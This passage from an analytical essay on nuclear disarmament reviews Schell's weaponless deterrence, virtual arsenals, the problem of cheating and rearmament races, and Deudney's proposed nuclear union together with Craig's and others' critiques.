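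Schell compared this to chess, where skilled players stop once they can see that further moves will not change the result.

Schell's wish to freeze the political status quo was different from the aim of the nuclear freeze campaign of the same years, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. One million people gathered in Central Park on 12 June 1982 to call for a freeze, according to The Nation's *The Growing Nuclear Peril*. The writer Bill McKibben later credited Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* with an outsized role in the movement.

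If the freeze campaign had succeeded, the arms race would have stopped with every existing weapon still in place. Roy McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* for the Peace Calendar, reckoned that a freeze was still 50,000 weapons away from disarmament. Schell wanted to freeze the two sides' political claims and get rid of the weapons, though his plan also began with a weapons freeze. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes the sequence as a freeze, then an agreement on abolition, and finally defenses against missiles.

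### Weaponless deterrence

Schell thought the stalemate would survive the abolition of nuclear weapons, even though the weapons had produced it, because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build them. He had arrived at this idea in a 1978 conversation with William Shawn of The New Yorker, as Ford (2009) recounts in *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*.

Christopher Ford, an American nonproliferation official under George W. Bush, later examined the idea more thoroughly than most. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, quotes Schell's reasoning that if one country suddenly built an arsenal to dominate the others, the threatened countries would use the same knowledge to build their own, and the old balance of terror would return. A country that foresaw this would have no reason to start. Schell called the arrangement "weaponless deterrence,"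 in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

But having a factory is a far better deterrent than only knowing the physics. A country with a factory and a stock of fissile material might need only weeks to make a bomb, instead of the years it might need with knowledge alone. Schell wanted countries to keep more than knowledge, so his agreement would permit "considerable preparations for the manufacture of nuclear arms" and regulate them, keeping the major powers in a defined state of readiness to rearm.

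Governments would therefore keep the means of making the weapons they had given up. International inspectors would look for cheating, and if they found it, the other countries would rearm. The other countries would also rearm if a government did so openly, so there is little practical difference between leaving the agreement and breaking it. The planners of 1946 had relied on a similar fear of retaliation, with a year or more of warning, but they wanted an international body to own the plants.

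Schell mainly hoped to gain time. When warheads sit on missiles, people live minutes away from annihilation. Taking the warheads off adds the time it takes to put them back, and dismantling them adds the time it takes to build new ones. McFarlane, who disliked most of *The Abolition*, thought this a considerable improvement. With nothing to launch, a false alarm also could not start a nuclear war, which was the accident people worried about most in the 1980s.

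Schell also wanted defenses against missiles and bombers, which was unusual for an opponent of nuclear weapons. Many strategists fear that when both sides have thousands of missiles, a good defense will tempt its owner to strike first. Schell argued that this changes once the missiles are gone, because a cheater would have only a small, untested force, built in secret, against a large defensive system tested in the open. But the cheater may have defenses too. Ford cites analysts who would ban defenses because countries responding to a breach would at first have only a few weapons and would need those to get through.

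Many people who shared Schell's goal disliked his method. McFarlane objected that the plan kept deterrence, which the peace movement wanted to end. Schell had written that he unconditionally refused to support using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them. That position is hard to reconcile with a plan in which countries keep the peace by being ready to rebuild the weapons, because this readiness deters others only if they believe the weapons might be used.

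### Zuckerman's questions

Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British defense ministry, reviewed *The Abolition* for The New York Review of Books in June 1984. He thought it amounted to "agree to agree." If the task was to freeze the status quo, he wanted to know whose status quo, who would preserve it and how.

Zuckerman himself quoted Schell's answer to the last two questions. Schell said that each nation would keep to the agreement, without world police to enforce it, because it knew that a breakdown would benefit nobody.

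It is harder to answer the question of whose status quo the plan would preserve. In 1984 the status quo included Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which many Poles and Czechs had never accepted. That control collapsed within seven years, largely through pressure from inside those countries. An agreement to keep the political map unchanged would have committed its signatories to opposing these changes. Schell's plan works better as a promise not to change borders by force, which leaves people free to change their own governments. But Moscow might have refused to sign that version if it thought it needed its army to hold the bloc together. The stalemate was also limited to the superpowers. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars since 1947 and had not settled their claims to Kashmir.

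John Clarke, a reader from the Bronx, complained that Zuckerman had ignored the book's main argument, which Clarke took to be that a country didn't need existing weapons if it could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman replied in The New York Review of Books that October. He said he had no answer to the argument as Clarke put it, but that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons, partly because it was impossible to rearm in a month after giving up everything. The unwillingness of governments to disarm in 1984 does not show that they were right. Whether a country could rearm in a month is a factual question about manufacturing, and the answer depends on how much the country keeps.

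### Virtual arsenals

Later designs kept much of the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons after all assembled weapons had been dismantled. This preserved ability is called a virtual arsenal, a term that became common in the 1990s. The fullest treatment of the idea was a 1997 collection of essays edited by the political scientist Michael Mazarr.

Mazarr proposed to take every nuclear weapon out of service by partly dismantling it, for example by removing the warhead from the missile. Countries would keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, faster than Zuckerman's month. However, a stored warhead is still a bomb, and a determined government could put it on an airplane. Mazarr's arsenals would therefore be closer to the missile forces of the Cold War than Schell's idle factories would be.

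A 1993 RAND Corporation study described a mixed version in which the major powers would each keep a small number of real weapons to deter attacks on their homelands, and would plan to be able to rebuild many hundreds more within months. Daniel Deudney also included virtual arsenals in his proposal for a nuclear union.

The United States was already doing something similar on a modest scale. From 1994 the Clinton administration reduced its deployed weapons but kept others in storage in case relations with Russia worsened. The Bush administration hoped to rely less on stored warheads and more on factories that could make new ones quickly. In February 2007, Ford realized in Geneva that the same logic might allow a reduction to zero weapons. He had never heard of Schell's version, and he later joked that none of his conservative colleagues seemed to have read *The Abolition*. The US government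 endorsed the idea as worth studying in 2007.

Ford's version differs from Schell's in emphasis. He thought knowledge alone would deter nobody, so a country would need to keep equipment, materials and trained people ready. A government would have to fund a weapons industry that made no weapons, perhaps for decades, and replace skilled people as they retired.

Harald Müller, a German scholar of disarmament, argues that the people who would run that industry would have an interest in preventing the final abolition of virtual arsenals, and that their work would sustain the belief that nuclear war is possible at any time. He would accept virtual arsenals only as a stage toward more complete disarmament.

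### How far ahead a cheater could get

An example with invented numbers shows what weaponless deterrence depends on. Two rival countries have no nuclear weapons. Each needs eight weeks to get its bomb factories running and can then make five weapons a week. One starts in secret, and the other notices two weeks later and starts at once.

The cheater's factories are running at the end of week eight and its rival's at the end of week ten. For two weeks only the cheater is making weapons, and it makes ten. After that both make five a week. The cheater stays ten ahead, but this matters less and less as the totals grow. If the rival notices later, the head start grows:

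| Rival notices after | Rival's production begins after | Cheater produces alone for | Cheater's weapons by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 |
| 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 |
| 8 weeks | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 40 |
| 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 12 weeks | 60 |

If both countries take equally long to rebuild, the cheater's head start equals the time its rival takes to notice. When the rival notices after two weeks, the cheater is the only one with nuclear weapons for two weeks, whether rebuilding takes eight weeks or six months. A cheater that can rebuild faster than its rival gets a longer head start. If it needs six weeks and the rival needs ten, it has the only nuclear weapons for six weeks, even if the rival notices after two. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected countries with virtual arsenals to worry incessantly about falling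 behind in this way.

Slow rebuilding helps in a different way, by giving the rival more time to respond. In the first row, the rival has six weeks of warning, which it can use for threats, sanctions or a conventional air raid. If rebuilding took twenty weeks, the rival would have eighteen.

The table also assumes that a government acts as soon as it notices a violation. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, doubted this. He pointed out that Allied inspectors ignored evidence of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and argued that officials avoid finding a violation when the consequences are unpleasant. Under Schell's plan the consequence would be a new nuclear arms race, and each week that ministers spent doubting the evidence would add a week to the cheater's head start.

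Ten weapons could be decisive if the rival's factories are easy to destroy. If the rival has only one factory, above ground, the cheater can destroy it with its first bomb, or with conventional bombers before it has any bombs, and the rival can't catch up. But if the rival has twelve sites buried so deeply that each takes two nuclear weapons to destroy, a two-week head start lets the cheater destroy only five, leaving seven to begin production. With four weeks it can destroy ten, leaving two. With eight weeks it can destroy all twelve and have weapons left over.

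Schell wrote that the capacity to rearm must be able to survive a first strike, and nearly everyone who has studied the idea since agrees. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think modern tunneling makes it feasible to bury and disperse the sites. Ford is less confident, because a country has to protect the whole chain from fissile material to assembled warheads to the missiles and communications that would make them usable, and an attacker only has to break one link. A submarine on patrol with its missiles already loaded is much harder to put out of action than that chain.

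Hardening would also help a cheater, because deep bunkers would protect its factories from an air raid as well as they protect its victim's. The more a treaty relies on bunkers to guarantee retaliation, the less the victim could do to stop the cheater in its six weeks of warning. Inspecting the bunkers would also reveal targets, as inspecting Soviet plants would have done in 1946.

### A race to rearm

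The best-known objection to the plan came from the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory. He wrote in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." If a major war broke out or seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding their weapons, and would start to rebuild its own. The first to finish might use its weapons to stop the others from finishing. Governments would therefore keep plans to rearm at a moment's notice and would pick targets in advance.

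The country in the example above started rebuilding in secret to gain an advantage. In Schelling's scenario, even countries that never planned to cheat might both start rebuilding in a crisis, because each fears that the other already has. An inspector's report that a factory has reopened would speed up the race. Critics compare this to the summer of 1914, when the European powers mobilized their armies partly because they were afraid of being late.

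Mazarr replied that governments would be very unlikely to adopt a policy of launching weapons as they assembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing because a country that is losing a war and briefly has the only bombs may not follow its stated policy. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought the first rebuilt weapons would make the situation more stable because each side would then have something to retaliate with. Ford points out that Blair comes close to conceding that existing weapons are safer than virtual ones.

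Factories that could survive an attack would weaken Schelling's objection but not remove it, because any government would still prefer to finish rebuilding first. A government that knows its sites can survive ten bombs has less reason to panic, and its enemy has less to gain from dropping them.

Schelling's argument applies to every form of abolition, because no treaty can remove the ability to rebuild. A treaty that also banned the factories would make the race to rebuild slower and its outcome less predictable. The nervous world he describes should be compared with the present one, in which leaders could destroy each other's countries within an hour. Abolition might make nuclear use more likely in a given war, but would make the scale of that use much smaller, at least at first. Schell had good reason to accept that trade-off because he cared most about human extinction, but a government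 that cares most about avoiding any nuclear attack on its own cities might well refuse it.

Waltz objected more fundamentally that only finished weapons can deter. "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods," he wrote. This seems too strong. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to promise that the alliance still held, and the Japanese foreign minister announced that Japan did not need nuclear weapons. Ford treats this as a case of a country benefiting from weapons it could build but hadn't. The case shows that unbuilt weapons can influence an ally, which is easier than deterring an enemy.

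Waltz's argument is stronger for short wars. If an army can seize a city such as Hamburg in three weeks and the victim needs eight weeks to rebuild its first bomb, the invasion will be over well before the victim is armed. The victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to recover one city, and the invader might not believe the threat. This was a serious problem for Schell's stalemate, because NATO in the 1980s relied on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion and refused to promise not to use them first. A country that fears a stronger neighbor's army may also decide that it is safer if both sides have nuclear weapons than if neither does. In that case, the threat that others will rearm will not stop it from building a bomb.

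How to prevent rearmament during a future war remains an open question. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) still listed it as one of two central problems for disarmament. O'Hanlon (2017), in *The dangers of rushing to a nuclear free world*, wants an abolition treaty to include clear rules for how major powers could temporarily rearm after a violation. Such rules might slow a race that both sides would rather stop, but they would do little in a war that one side is already losing.

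### Enforcement

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the nuclear policy specialists George Perkovich and James Acton asked what existing nuclear powers would need before they could disarm safely, and paid close attention to who would punish violations. India, for example, was unlikely to accept enforcement by a Security Council in which five other former nuclear powers had vetoes and it did not. They suggested that India might want a permanent seat with a veto. That would settle India's grievance, but it would also let one more country block penalties.

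They also saw no reason for anyone to trust the rules of a world without nuclear weapons if the world could not make North Korea disarm or get Iran to follow the rules. They thought it was too early to commit to abolition.

Schell replied in the same volume with *The Power of Abolition*. He admired the detail in Perkovich and Acton's work but thought they had set aside the reasons for wanting abolition, and that without those reasons each obstacle became a precondition. Israel's arsenal, for instance, protects it today but also gives its neighbors a motive to build their own. Schell thought a fair assessment would compare the risks of disarming with the risks of letting nuclear weapons spread. He wanted governments to commit to abolition first and work out the last steps on the way. He expected this commitment to make the other disputes easier to resolve, because Russia and China would never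 let Iran build a bomb if they were giving up their own.

This last claim is plausible but unproven. Governments can want a neighbor disarmed and still leave the burden of disarming it to others. North Korea has kept its weapons and built more since the exchange, so one of the conditions Perkovich and Acton set is further from being met than it was in 2009. Schell could answer that nobody has tried his approach, because the great powers never made the commitment he had in mind.

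Schell noted that his critics had not discussed the hardest case, a violation by a great power. If Russia broke the agreement, he wrote, neither the United States nor anyone else could do anything to stop it except return to nuclear armament. He had held the same view in 1984. The plan has no penalty for a great power except rearmament, which would end the agreement.

That penalty also hurts the countries that impose it. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, doubted that an American president would restart production if doing so would set off nuclear programs around the world, unless the threat was extraordinary. About forty countries already had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Schell thought the balance between unarmed countries would be simpler than the Cold War balance, but he also expected knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons to spread across the globe.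 Ford thinks the result would be far more complicated, with dozens of countries each watching how fast the others could rebuild. A country that expects its rivals to hesitate for these reasons has less reason to fear that they will rearm if it cheats.

In their closing reply to critics, Perkovich and Acton quoted two commentators who warned that demands for guaranteed security before disarmament can easily become a pretext for preserving the status quo. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) argue that preventing nuclear war requires governments to concentrate more on politics than on the number or quality of their weapons. Schell had hoped to postpone settling political disputes by freezing them in place. But rivals that disarm before settling their disputes will go on competing over territory and allies with conventional forces,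 and under his plan their bomb factories would be ready to reopen.

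## Daniel Deudney's nuclear union without a world state

Schell's plan had few institutions, because he expected each country's fear of its rivals to keep all of them disarmed. Daniel Deudney, who teaches international relations at Johns Hopkins University, has spent four decades on a design with many more. He would keep virtual arsenals but put them under a common constitution, with mutual monitoring, courts, and rules about who may decide to use a nuclear weapon. This "nuclear union", as he calls it, would have authority only over nuclear weapons and almost no force of its own.

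The earliest version, *Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 1983), was largely about technology. It described a "transparency revolution" in which military satellites, sensors and communication links had spread a web of electronic intelligence over the earth. Deudney thought the arms race was making war easier to start by mistake. Starting a nuclear war would have required a major political misjudgment under the older strategy of mutual assured destruction, but a major human error could be enough under newer strategies for using nuclear weapons in battle. He expected governments to entrust the decision to automatic devices next, and then a malfunction could start a war.

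The same satellites could also let countries check on each other, and Deudney wanted to build a security system around that. According to a short, admiring review in the magazine RAIN (1984), the plan required governments to keep weapons out of space so that the monitoring equipment could work there safely.

Deudney later added a theory of government in *Nuclear Weapons and the Waning of the Real-State* (1995) and developed it in the book *Bounding Power* (2007) and the article "Going Critical" (2019). His 2024 chapter on nuclear one-worldism describes the union's measures in the most detail.

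### Why anarchy is dangerous and conquest cannot end it

Deudney's case against anarchy in *Bounding Power*, as Craig summarizes it, begins with the claim that states have had to grow whenever weapons became too destructive for existing states to protect their people. The Second World War overwhelmed states of European size and left two of continental size, the United States and the Soviet Union. Hydrogen bombs on long-range missiles can destroy even those. By this reasoning, only a political unit that covers the whole planet is now large enough to protect anyone.

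Deudney thinks the nuclear danger looks worse today than it did to the world federalists of the 1940s. Scientists have since calculated that soot from burning cities could cool the continents for several years and ruin harvests, so a large attack might be suicidal even if the victim never fired back. Historians have found that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear use than people had realized. Deudney also worries about how common accidents with nuclear weapons have been, and that private groups might get a weapon.

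The record of deterrence is a weaker reply to this argument than it seems. In an essay on whether disarmament could bring nuclear peace, Craig points out that nobody has ever launched a war to conquer or overthrow a state that had nuclear weapons. But if the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one, and it would have a 63 percent chance of suffering one in the next hundred. Eighty years without nuclear war make a very high annual risk unlikely, but they are consistent with a risk too high to accept for another century.

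Small states used to be joined into large ones by conquest, and this might still have worked on a world scale for a few years after 1945. Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for a war on the Soviet Union as the only way left to get a world government. Once the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal, such a war would have destroyed both sides. In his 2016 interview, Deudney called it a paradox that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but also block conquest, the way people used to leave it.

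### Government without a state

Deudney gets around the paradox by questioning whether a world government has to be a world state. The "real-state," as he calls it, protects its people by concentrating weapons and the authority to use them. He thinks this worked when weapons were scarce and slow. Now that they are plentiful and fast, he wants states to do roughly the reverse, by standing down their forces, slowing them and spreading control over them more widely. He regards arms control as an early form of this, and his main question is whether it can go far enough in time.

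If states completed such a union, they would have an order that Deudney calls negarchy. Its members restrain each other through rules and divided powers, so none can do as it likes or rule the rest. His historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force but the states had too little autonomy to count as separate countries.

That example is only partly reassuring, since the arrangement broke down into civil war after 74 years. The war began when southern states tried to leave and the federal government refused to let them. Deudney's nuclear union would avoid that particular dispute by allowing members to leave.

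A worldwide union could also manage with less power than the early United States had. As Craig explains the argument, ordinary states need armies and strong executives partly because other states threaten them. A union of all countries would have no foreign countries to fight, so its founders could deny it the means to threaten anybody. Unlike the minimal world federalists, who wanted a central body to hold the world's only nuclear weapons, Deudney would let no one have them.

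The 2024 chapter turns this into three rules. No actor, including the union itself, may possess deployed nuclear weapons. The union's common bodies would ideally have only "the most residual capacities for violence." The union would be a confederation, so its constitution would state how a member may withdraw. Deudney has compared nuclear-age states to eggs and the union to an egg carton, which keeps the fragile eggs from hitting each other.

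The right to withdraw matters more here than in most treaties, because a departing member would take a virtual arsenal with it. The chapter sets no notice period and no penalty for leaving. As under Schell's plan, the other members could respond by rebuilding their own weapons.

### Fissile material

The first of Deudney's four groups of measures concerns fissile material. The world has only a small amount of it, roughly enough to fill a high school gymnasium. Instruments can detect its radiation, though highly enriched uranium emits little and is fairly easy to shield.

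Deudney would begin with a fissile-material cut-off treaty, an idea governments have discussed in various forms. In his version, states would first draw up a full inventory of existing fissile material, then stop producing plutonium and reduce the enrichment of uranium.

An inventory is hard to complete because it has to cover decades of past production. Suppose a country has made 100 metric tons of fissile material, its records are accurate to within 1 percent, and a bomb takes eight kilograms. Inspectors could account for everything the records allow them to check and still miss a metric ton, enough for 125 bombs. The American Joint Chiefs therefore had a point when they rejected a "99% guarantee." A country that had hidden finished bombs before the inventory would be especially dangerous because it would not need to rebuild, so its rivals would have no warning time.

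Deudney considers three options for the remaining nuclear material. A global military guardian could take charge of it, states could burn it in reactors or bury it deep underground, or they could keep a virtual arsenal. He expects nuclear states to resist the first two, and prefers the third. Each member would keep its capacity to rebuild weapons in isolated, massively hardened sites defended against aircraft and missiles. The sites would be alike in every member state, and members would closely monitor each other's.

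Deudney wants the union to have what engineers call graceful degradation, meaning it would fail in stages instead of all at once. If it broke down, its members would be back to building their first few weapons, rather than returning overnight to thousands of missiles on alert. This is an advantage over a plan that works only as long as everyone obeys.

The requirement that sites be alike is awkward, however. If it covers every member, the union would have to give bomb-making capacity to countries that have never had nuclear weapons, such as Brazil or Indonesia. If it covers only the former nuclear powers, those powers would keep their privileged position, and other countries would have less reason to join.

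### Tests and laboratories

Controls on material do not restrain the search for better weapons, which Deudney considers a danger in itself. Each side in an arms race fears what the other may invent next, and a new invention can make a treaty obsolete. He argues that test bans have been among the most effective arms control measures because they hamper both developing and deploying weapons.

Deudney would like to intervene earlier, somewhere between the scientific discovery and the finished design. As a first step, all states would publish the results of their weapons tests or, better still, test only jointly with all the others. The next step is a version of the "open labs" idea that Niels Bohr proposed early in the nuclear age. Most basic science is already open, and Deudney wants to keep it open through large joint projects like the International Space Station. His model is Antarctica,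 where countries combine disarmament with open science and visits at short notice. He admits that extending this openness to weapons design would be radical.

Open weapons laboratories would make it difficult for one country to surprise the others, but they could also teach the others how to build whatever the laboratories had discovered. The planners of 1946 tried to avoid this by reserving research on atomic explosives for the international owner. Deudney's proposal may be safe among countries that already know how to make advanced weapons, but it is harder to defend in a union open to every country.

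McKenna (*In Search of Global Security*, 2021) doubts that states should restrain innovation in weapons at all. He argues that more precise weapons may replace ones that kill civilians indiscriminately, and that inventive people will keep thinking of new weapons whatever the rules are. His first point is a good argument against a blanket ban. It is weaker against limits on nuclear weapons, because they are so destructive that most uses would be indiscriminate even if the weapons were precise.

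### Who may decide

In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the design of the missile force leaves only minutes to decide. Deudney calls such command arrangements despotic. He argues that nuclear weapons have made even democracies more secretive and monarchical, so he cares about how nuclear states are governed internally as well as the relations between them.

The remedy is concurrent authority, in which more than one independent body must consent before a weapon can be used. For example, a legislature might have to approve a president's order. According to the interviewer in Deudney's 2016 interview, *Bounding Power* contains another version, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes and release them only under certain conditions. These rules would come after the changes to the weapons, because shared consent is impractical when missiles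 may land in twenty minutes and becomes practical only once the bombs are disassembled.

Deudney wants states to write the rules into their own constitutions in parallel. Each country would restrain its own leaders in return for the others doing the same, with no enforcer above them. But a constitution binds leaders only if officers and judges are prepared to defy leaders who break it. An American general might well refuse an order that Congress had not approved. Foreign governments would have little reason to expect the same of a general in Moscow or Pyongyang, so the reform could look like a one-sided concession by the democracies.

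Deudney would also hold individuals criminally responsible for violations. Leaders and officials would lose part of the immunity they have when acting for a sovereign state, and courts with universal jurisdiction could try them. Common standards of policing would support the courts. The advantage of this approach is that it punishes the people who ordered a secret bomb program without bombing their country. It could work well against a fallen dictator or a scientist traveling abroad. It would be much harder to use against a sitting president who controls the police, since the union would have no troops to send.

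### Education and ceremony

The last group of measures addresses what Deudney calls nuclear forgetting. Few people ever see nuclear weapons, and fewer would think about them if they were locked in bunkers for fifty years. A generation that had forgotten why its grandparents gave them up might easily rebuild them.

Under Deudney's proposal, member states would teach the realities of nuclear weapons in parallel school courses, and their leaders would swear oaths and gather from time to time to pledge allegiance to the union's constitution. He also suggests that the members might occasionally set off a nuclear weapon in a remote place while the officials responsible for such weapons sit as close as is minimally safe. The explosion would presumably impress the officials, but it would require a working bomb and an exception to the test ban.

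The courses and ceremonies could start soonest. Countries without nuclear weapons that support the UN treaty banning them could adopt these among themselves, then invite and press the nuclear states to join. That would build support for the union but leave every warhead where it is. The nuclear states would have to make all the hardest decisions, and they are the least likely to take part at the start.

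### Craig's objection

Campbell Craig agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but in 2019 they published opposing articles in the same journal. Craig holds, as Morgenthau did, that states will not disarm without certainty, and that only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war can provide it.

The difficulty grows as disarmament proceeds. In his essay on disarmament and nuclear peace, Craig imagines that the last two nuclear states are the United States, led by Bernie Sanders, and Russia, led by an autocrat with designs on Europe. If the United States gives up its last weapons and Russia has secretly kept a few, Russia can dominate the world. Craig asks committed supporters of disarmament whether they would want the United States to go ahead. He thinks the last nuclear powers would foresee this problem and never begin the final stage of disarmament.

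Deudney has written that all states, "even the most capable," would depend on the completed arms control regime for their security. Craig argues that in practice the regime would have to disarm every nuclear power and stop any state from secretly building a bomb afterward. Since a single hidden arsenal would be a mortal threat to the regime, it would need large powers of search and coercion, which would make it the hierarchy that Deudney set out to avoid.

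Craig also argues that the union would be American. In a 2012 paper, Deudney and the political scientist John Ikenberry called for the United States to promote democracy and liberal institutions, with the eventual aim of worldwide liberalism. Craig writes that only the United States had the money and military power to found the union, and only it could supply the forces to stop a violator. Russia and China would see the union as a *Pax Americana*, a peace on American terms, and refuse to join, much as Stalin did in 1946.

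If Russia and China refused to join, the liberal states could form a union without them. But its members would still face two hostile nuclear powers and have to stay heavily armed, which is roughly the present situation. They could instead wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but this might take forever, and Deudney says the danger is urgent. The United States could also try to gain such a lead in offensive weapons and missile defenses that its rivals had to submit. Success might end nuclear anarchy but would create an American world state, and the attempt could start a nuclear war.

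Craig himself recommends that the great powers compromise on a world state that none of them dominates, and then work out how to keep it from becoming a tyranny. He insists they must do so before a nuclear war, because afterward there may be too few survivors for it to matter.

### How far Deudney can answer

Deudney replies in part that Craig's alternative is even less likely. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) reports that he argues in "Going Critical" that states of every ideology want to survive. He thinks they are far more likely to agree on reductions that each can verify than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. This seems right, because a government that will not trust inspectors to find a rival's last ten bombs has no obvious reason to hand all its own bombs to a body that the rival might come to control.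 Craig shows that a monopoly of force would provide certainty once it existed, but he does not show how states that demand certainty would agree to create one.

The virtual arsenals also make the problem of the last two nuclear states less severe. Craig's example assumes that the United States has disarmed with no chance of rearming. Under the union, it would keep protected sites for rearming, so a Russia with a few hidden bombs would have a limited time to use its advantage. Craig fairly describes virtual arsenals as a halfway measure that takes cheating seriously but does not solve the nuclear problem. They reduce the certainty that states need, but whether they reduce it enough depends on how many bombs a cheater could hide and how many sites those bombs could destroy.

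Craig's charge of American dominance is less convincing today than the rest of his argument. He wrote of a "liberal hyperpower" with no equal, whereas Lewis-Jones describes a United States with two near-peer adversaries. Deudney himself said in the 2016 interview that the United States had in many ways turned from a leader in reforming world order into its major obstacle. His design also gives a dominant member less to control than the 1946 plan did, because members would watch each other's sites and no central authority would own the world's uranium mines.

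But a union can favor a country that does not run it. Craig observes that China has relied on a small nuclear arsenal instead of paying for large modern conventional forces, and that a few bombs protect North Korea from a far stronger United States. If every country gave up its deployed nuclear weapons, those with the best conventional forces would gain, and Deudney's four groups of measures include nothing to compensate the others. That gives weaker powers a better reason to refuse than any suspicion about who staffs the union's offices.

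Deudney's best historical evidence is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, the leader of an illiberal superpower, wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and Deudney credits this partly to ideas like his own. Soviet physicists such as Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's science adviser, had discussed arms control with Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences. Ronald Reagan, who had been active in the Los Angeles peace movement in the 1940s, wanted much the same thing as Gorbachev. The treaties that followed cut both arsenals substantially without a world state to enforce them.

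This shows that great powers can make deep cuts without certainty, but not that they would give up their last weapons, since each side still had thousands and could have survived a good deal of cheating. Gorbachev was also liberalizing his country at the time, so Craig could count him as a case of waiting for liberalism. Deudney himself writes that the arms control settlement has steadily unraveled, which he blames on states that failed to maintain it.

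Two of Craig's points remain unanswered. The union has no means of making a great power comply, and the inventory cannot prove that nobody has hidden a bomb. Deudney has also said little about how the nuclear states would come to join. A review of *Bounding Power* for the Carnegie Council criticized the book for not explaining how the world could reach such a government without too much violence or hierarchy. The 2024 chapter describes the finished institutions much more fully, but its only means of drawing in the nuclear states is the example of the non-nuclear ones.

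### An explanation from identity

Lewis-Jones, a political theorist at Cardiff University, thinks the debate between Craig and Deudney misses a prior question. If governments recognize that nuclear war threatens the survival of every state, why have they not already changed the system? He answers that states want ontological security, a stable sense of who they are, and will run physical risks to keep it. Nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves. He cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Hostility toward a familiar enemy can serve the same need for a stable identity, even when it makes war more likely.

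This would be a problem for both Craig and Deudney, because no improvement in inspection or enforcement would satisfy a government that is really attached to being a nuclear power. Lewis-Jones proposes addressing that attachment directly. Liberal states should recognize that threatening mass slaughter contradicts their own values, and the great powers should move to "common security," in which adversaries seek safety together. Illiberal powers would keep their rank and their sovereign rights.

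He infers too quickly that nuclear states cannot be pursuing survival, on the grounds that deterrence puts their survival at risk. Disarmament puts it at risk too, and a government may sincerely believe that deterrence is the smaller danger. His evidence for attachment is also mostly policy statements, which a government moved only by fear might have worded the same way. South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending, which fits his theory, but its military situation was also improving. Identity probably explains some of the resistance to disarmament, but it is unlikely to explain all of it while rivals can still cheat.

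### Would a nuclear war bring reform?

Deudney once expected, as many people have, that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into accepting the controls they now refuse. By 2016 he was less confident that "the deluge will lead to the covenant." A nuclear attack might instead set off a long period of more arms racing and nuclear use.

His second thoughts seem wise, since a country that has just lost a city may conclude that it needs more weapons, and a country that has won a war with one may conclude that they work. But his doubt also makes it harder to explain how the union would begin. He was already pessimistic that governments would adopt such controls in peacetime, and he now has no reason to expect a catastrophe to persuade them. According to Lewis-Jones, he acknowledges in "Going Critical" that the usual national approaches to security will probably prevail.

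### Restraint in space

In *Dark Skies* (2020) Deudney returned to the subject of his 1983 paper. He argues that the largest space program so far is the long-range missiles that would carry nuclear warheads through space, though few people think of them as a space program. They have shortened the time for decision to less than an hour anywhere on earth. Most nuclear arms control has limited these missiles and other means of delivery, so he regards much of it as arms control in space.

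Deudney would abolish ballistic missiles. As McKenna summarizes the case, this would reduce the fear of a first strike, ease the pressure on leaders in a crisis, and make missile defenses unnecessary. States could eliminate most of the missiles before deciding what to do with the warheads, since a bomb carried by airplane takes hours longer to arrive and the crew can turn back. The main obstacle is that satellite launchers can be converted to carry warheads, so a ban would require inspections of civilian rockets. Deudney also wants limits on anti-satellite weapons. *An Inflection Point for Space* (Perkovich 2022) describes how a recent Russian test on one of the country's own disused satellites left at least 1,500 pieces of debris in orbit.

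Deudney's most disputed proposal in *Dark Skies* is that humanity should give up colonizing space and building large structures there. He means this to last for at least the next several centuries, according to a review by Crawford (2022). He bases the proposal on his theory of the union, in which a world government can be weak and free because it has no outside enemies. Colonies on Mars or the asteroids would eventually become outsiders, perhaps well-armed ones, and the government on earth would then have a reason to concentrate power as ordinary states do.

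Crawford, a planetary scientist who favors exploration, replies that a world government would need some central power anyway to deal with dangers on earth. If people can design a federal government that stays free despite having that power, they could extend it to the colonies from the beginning. He notes that messages cross the solar system faster today than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. That is true, but more than messages held those states together. A government on earth could contact a rebellious colony within hours but would need months or years to send anyone there.

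Deudney wants states to prepare together against asteroids that might hit the earth. The ability to deflect asteroids could also be used to steer one toward a country, and he warns that it could produce "the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised." He would therefore give the work to an international consortium and have every state promise not to attempt it alone. McKenna objects that such a promise cannot rule out defection, and that the project is hard to reconcile with a ban on developing new weapons.

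## Keeping weapons out of Antarctica and outer space

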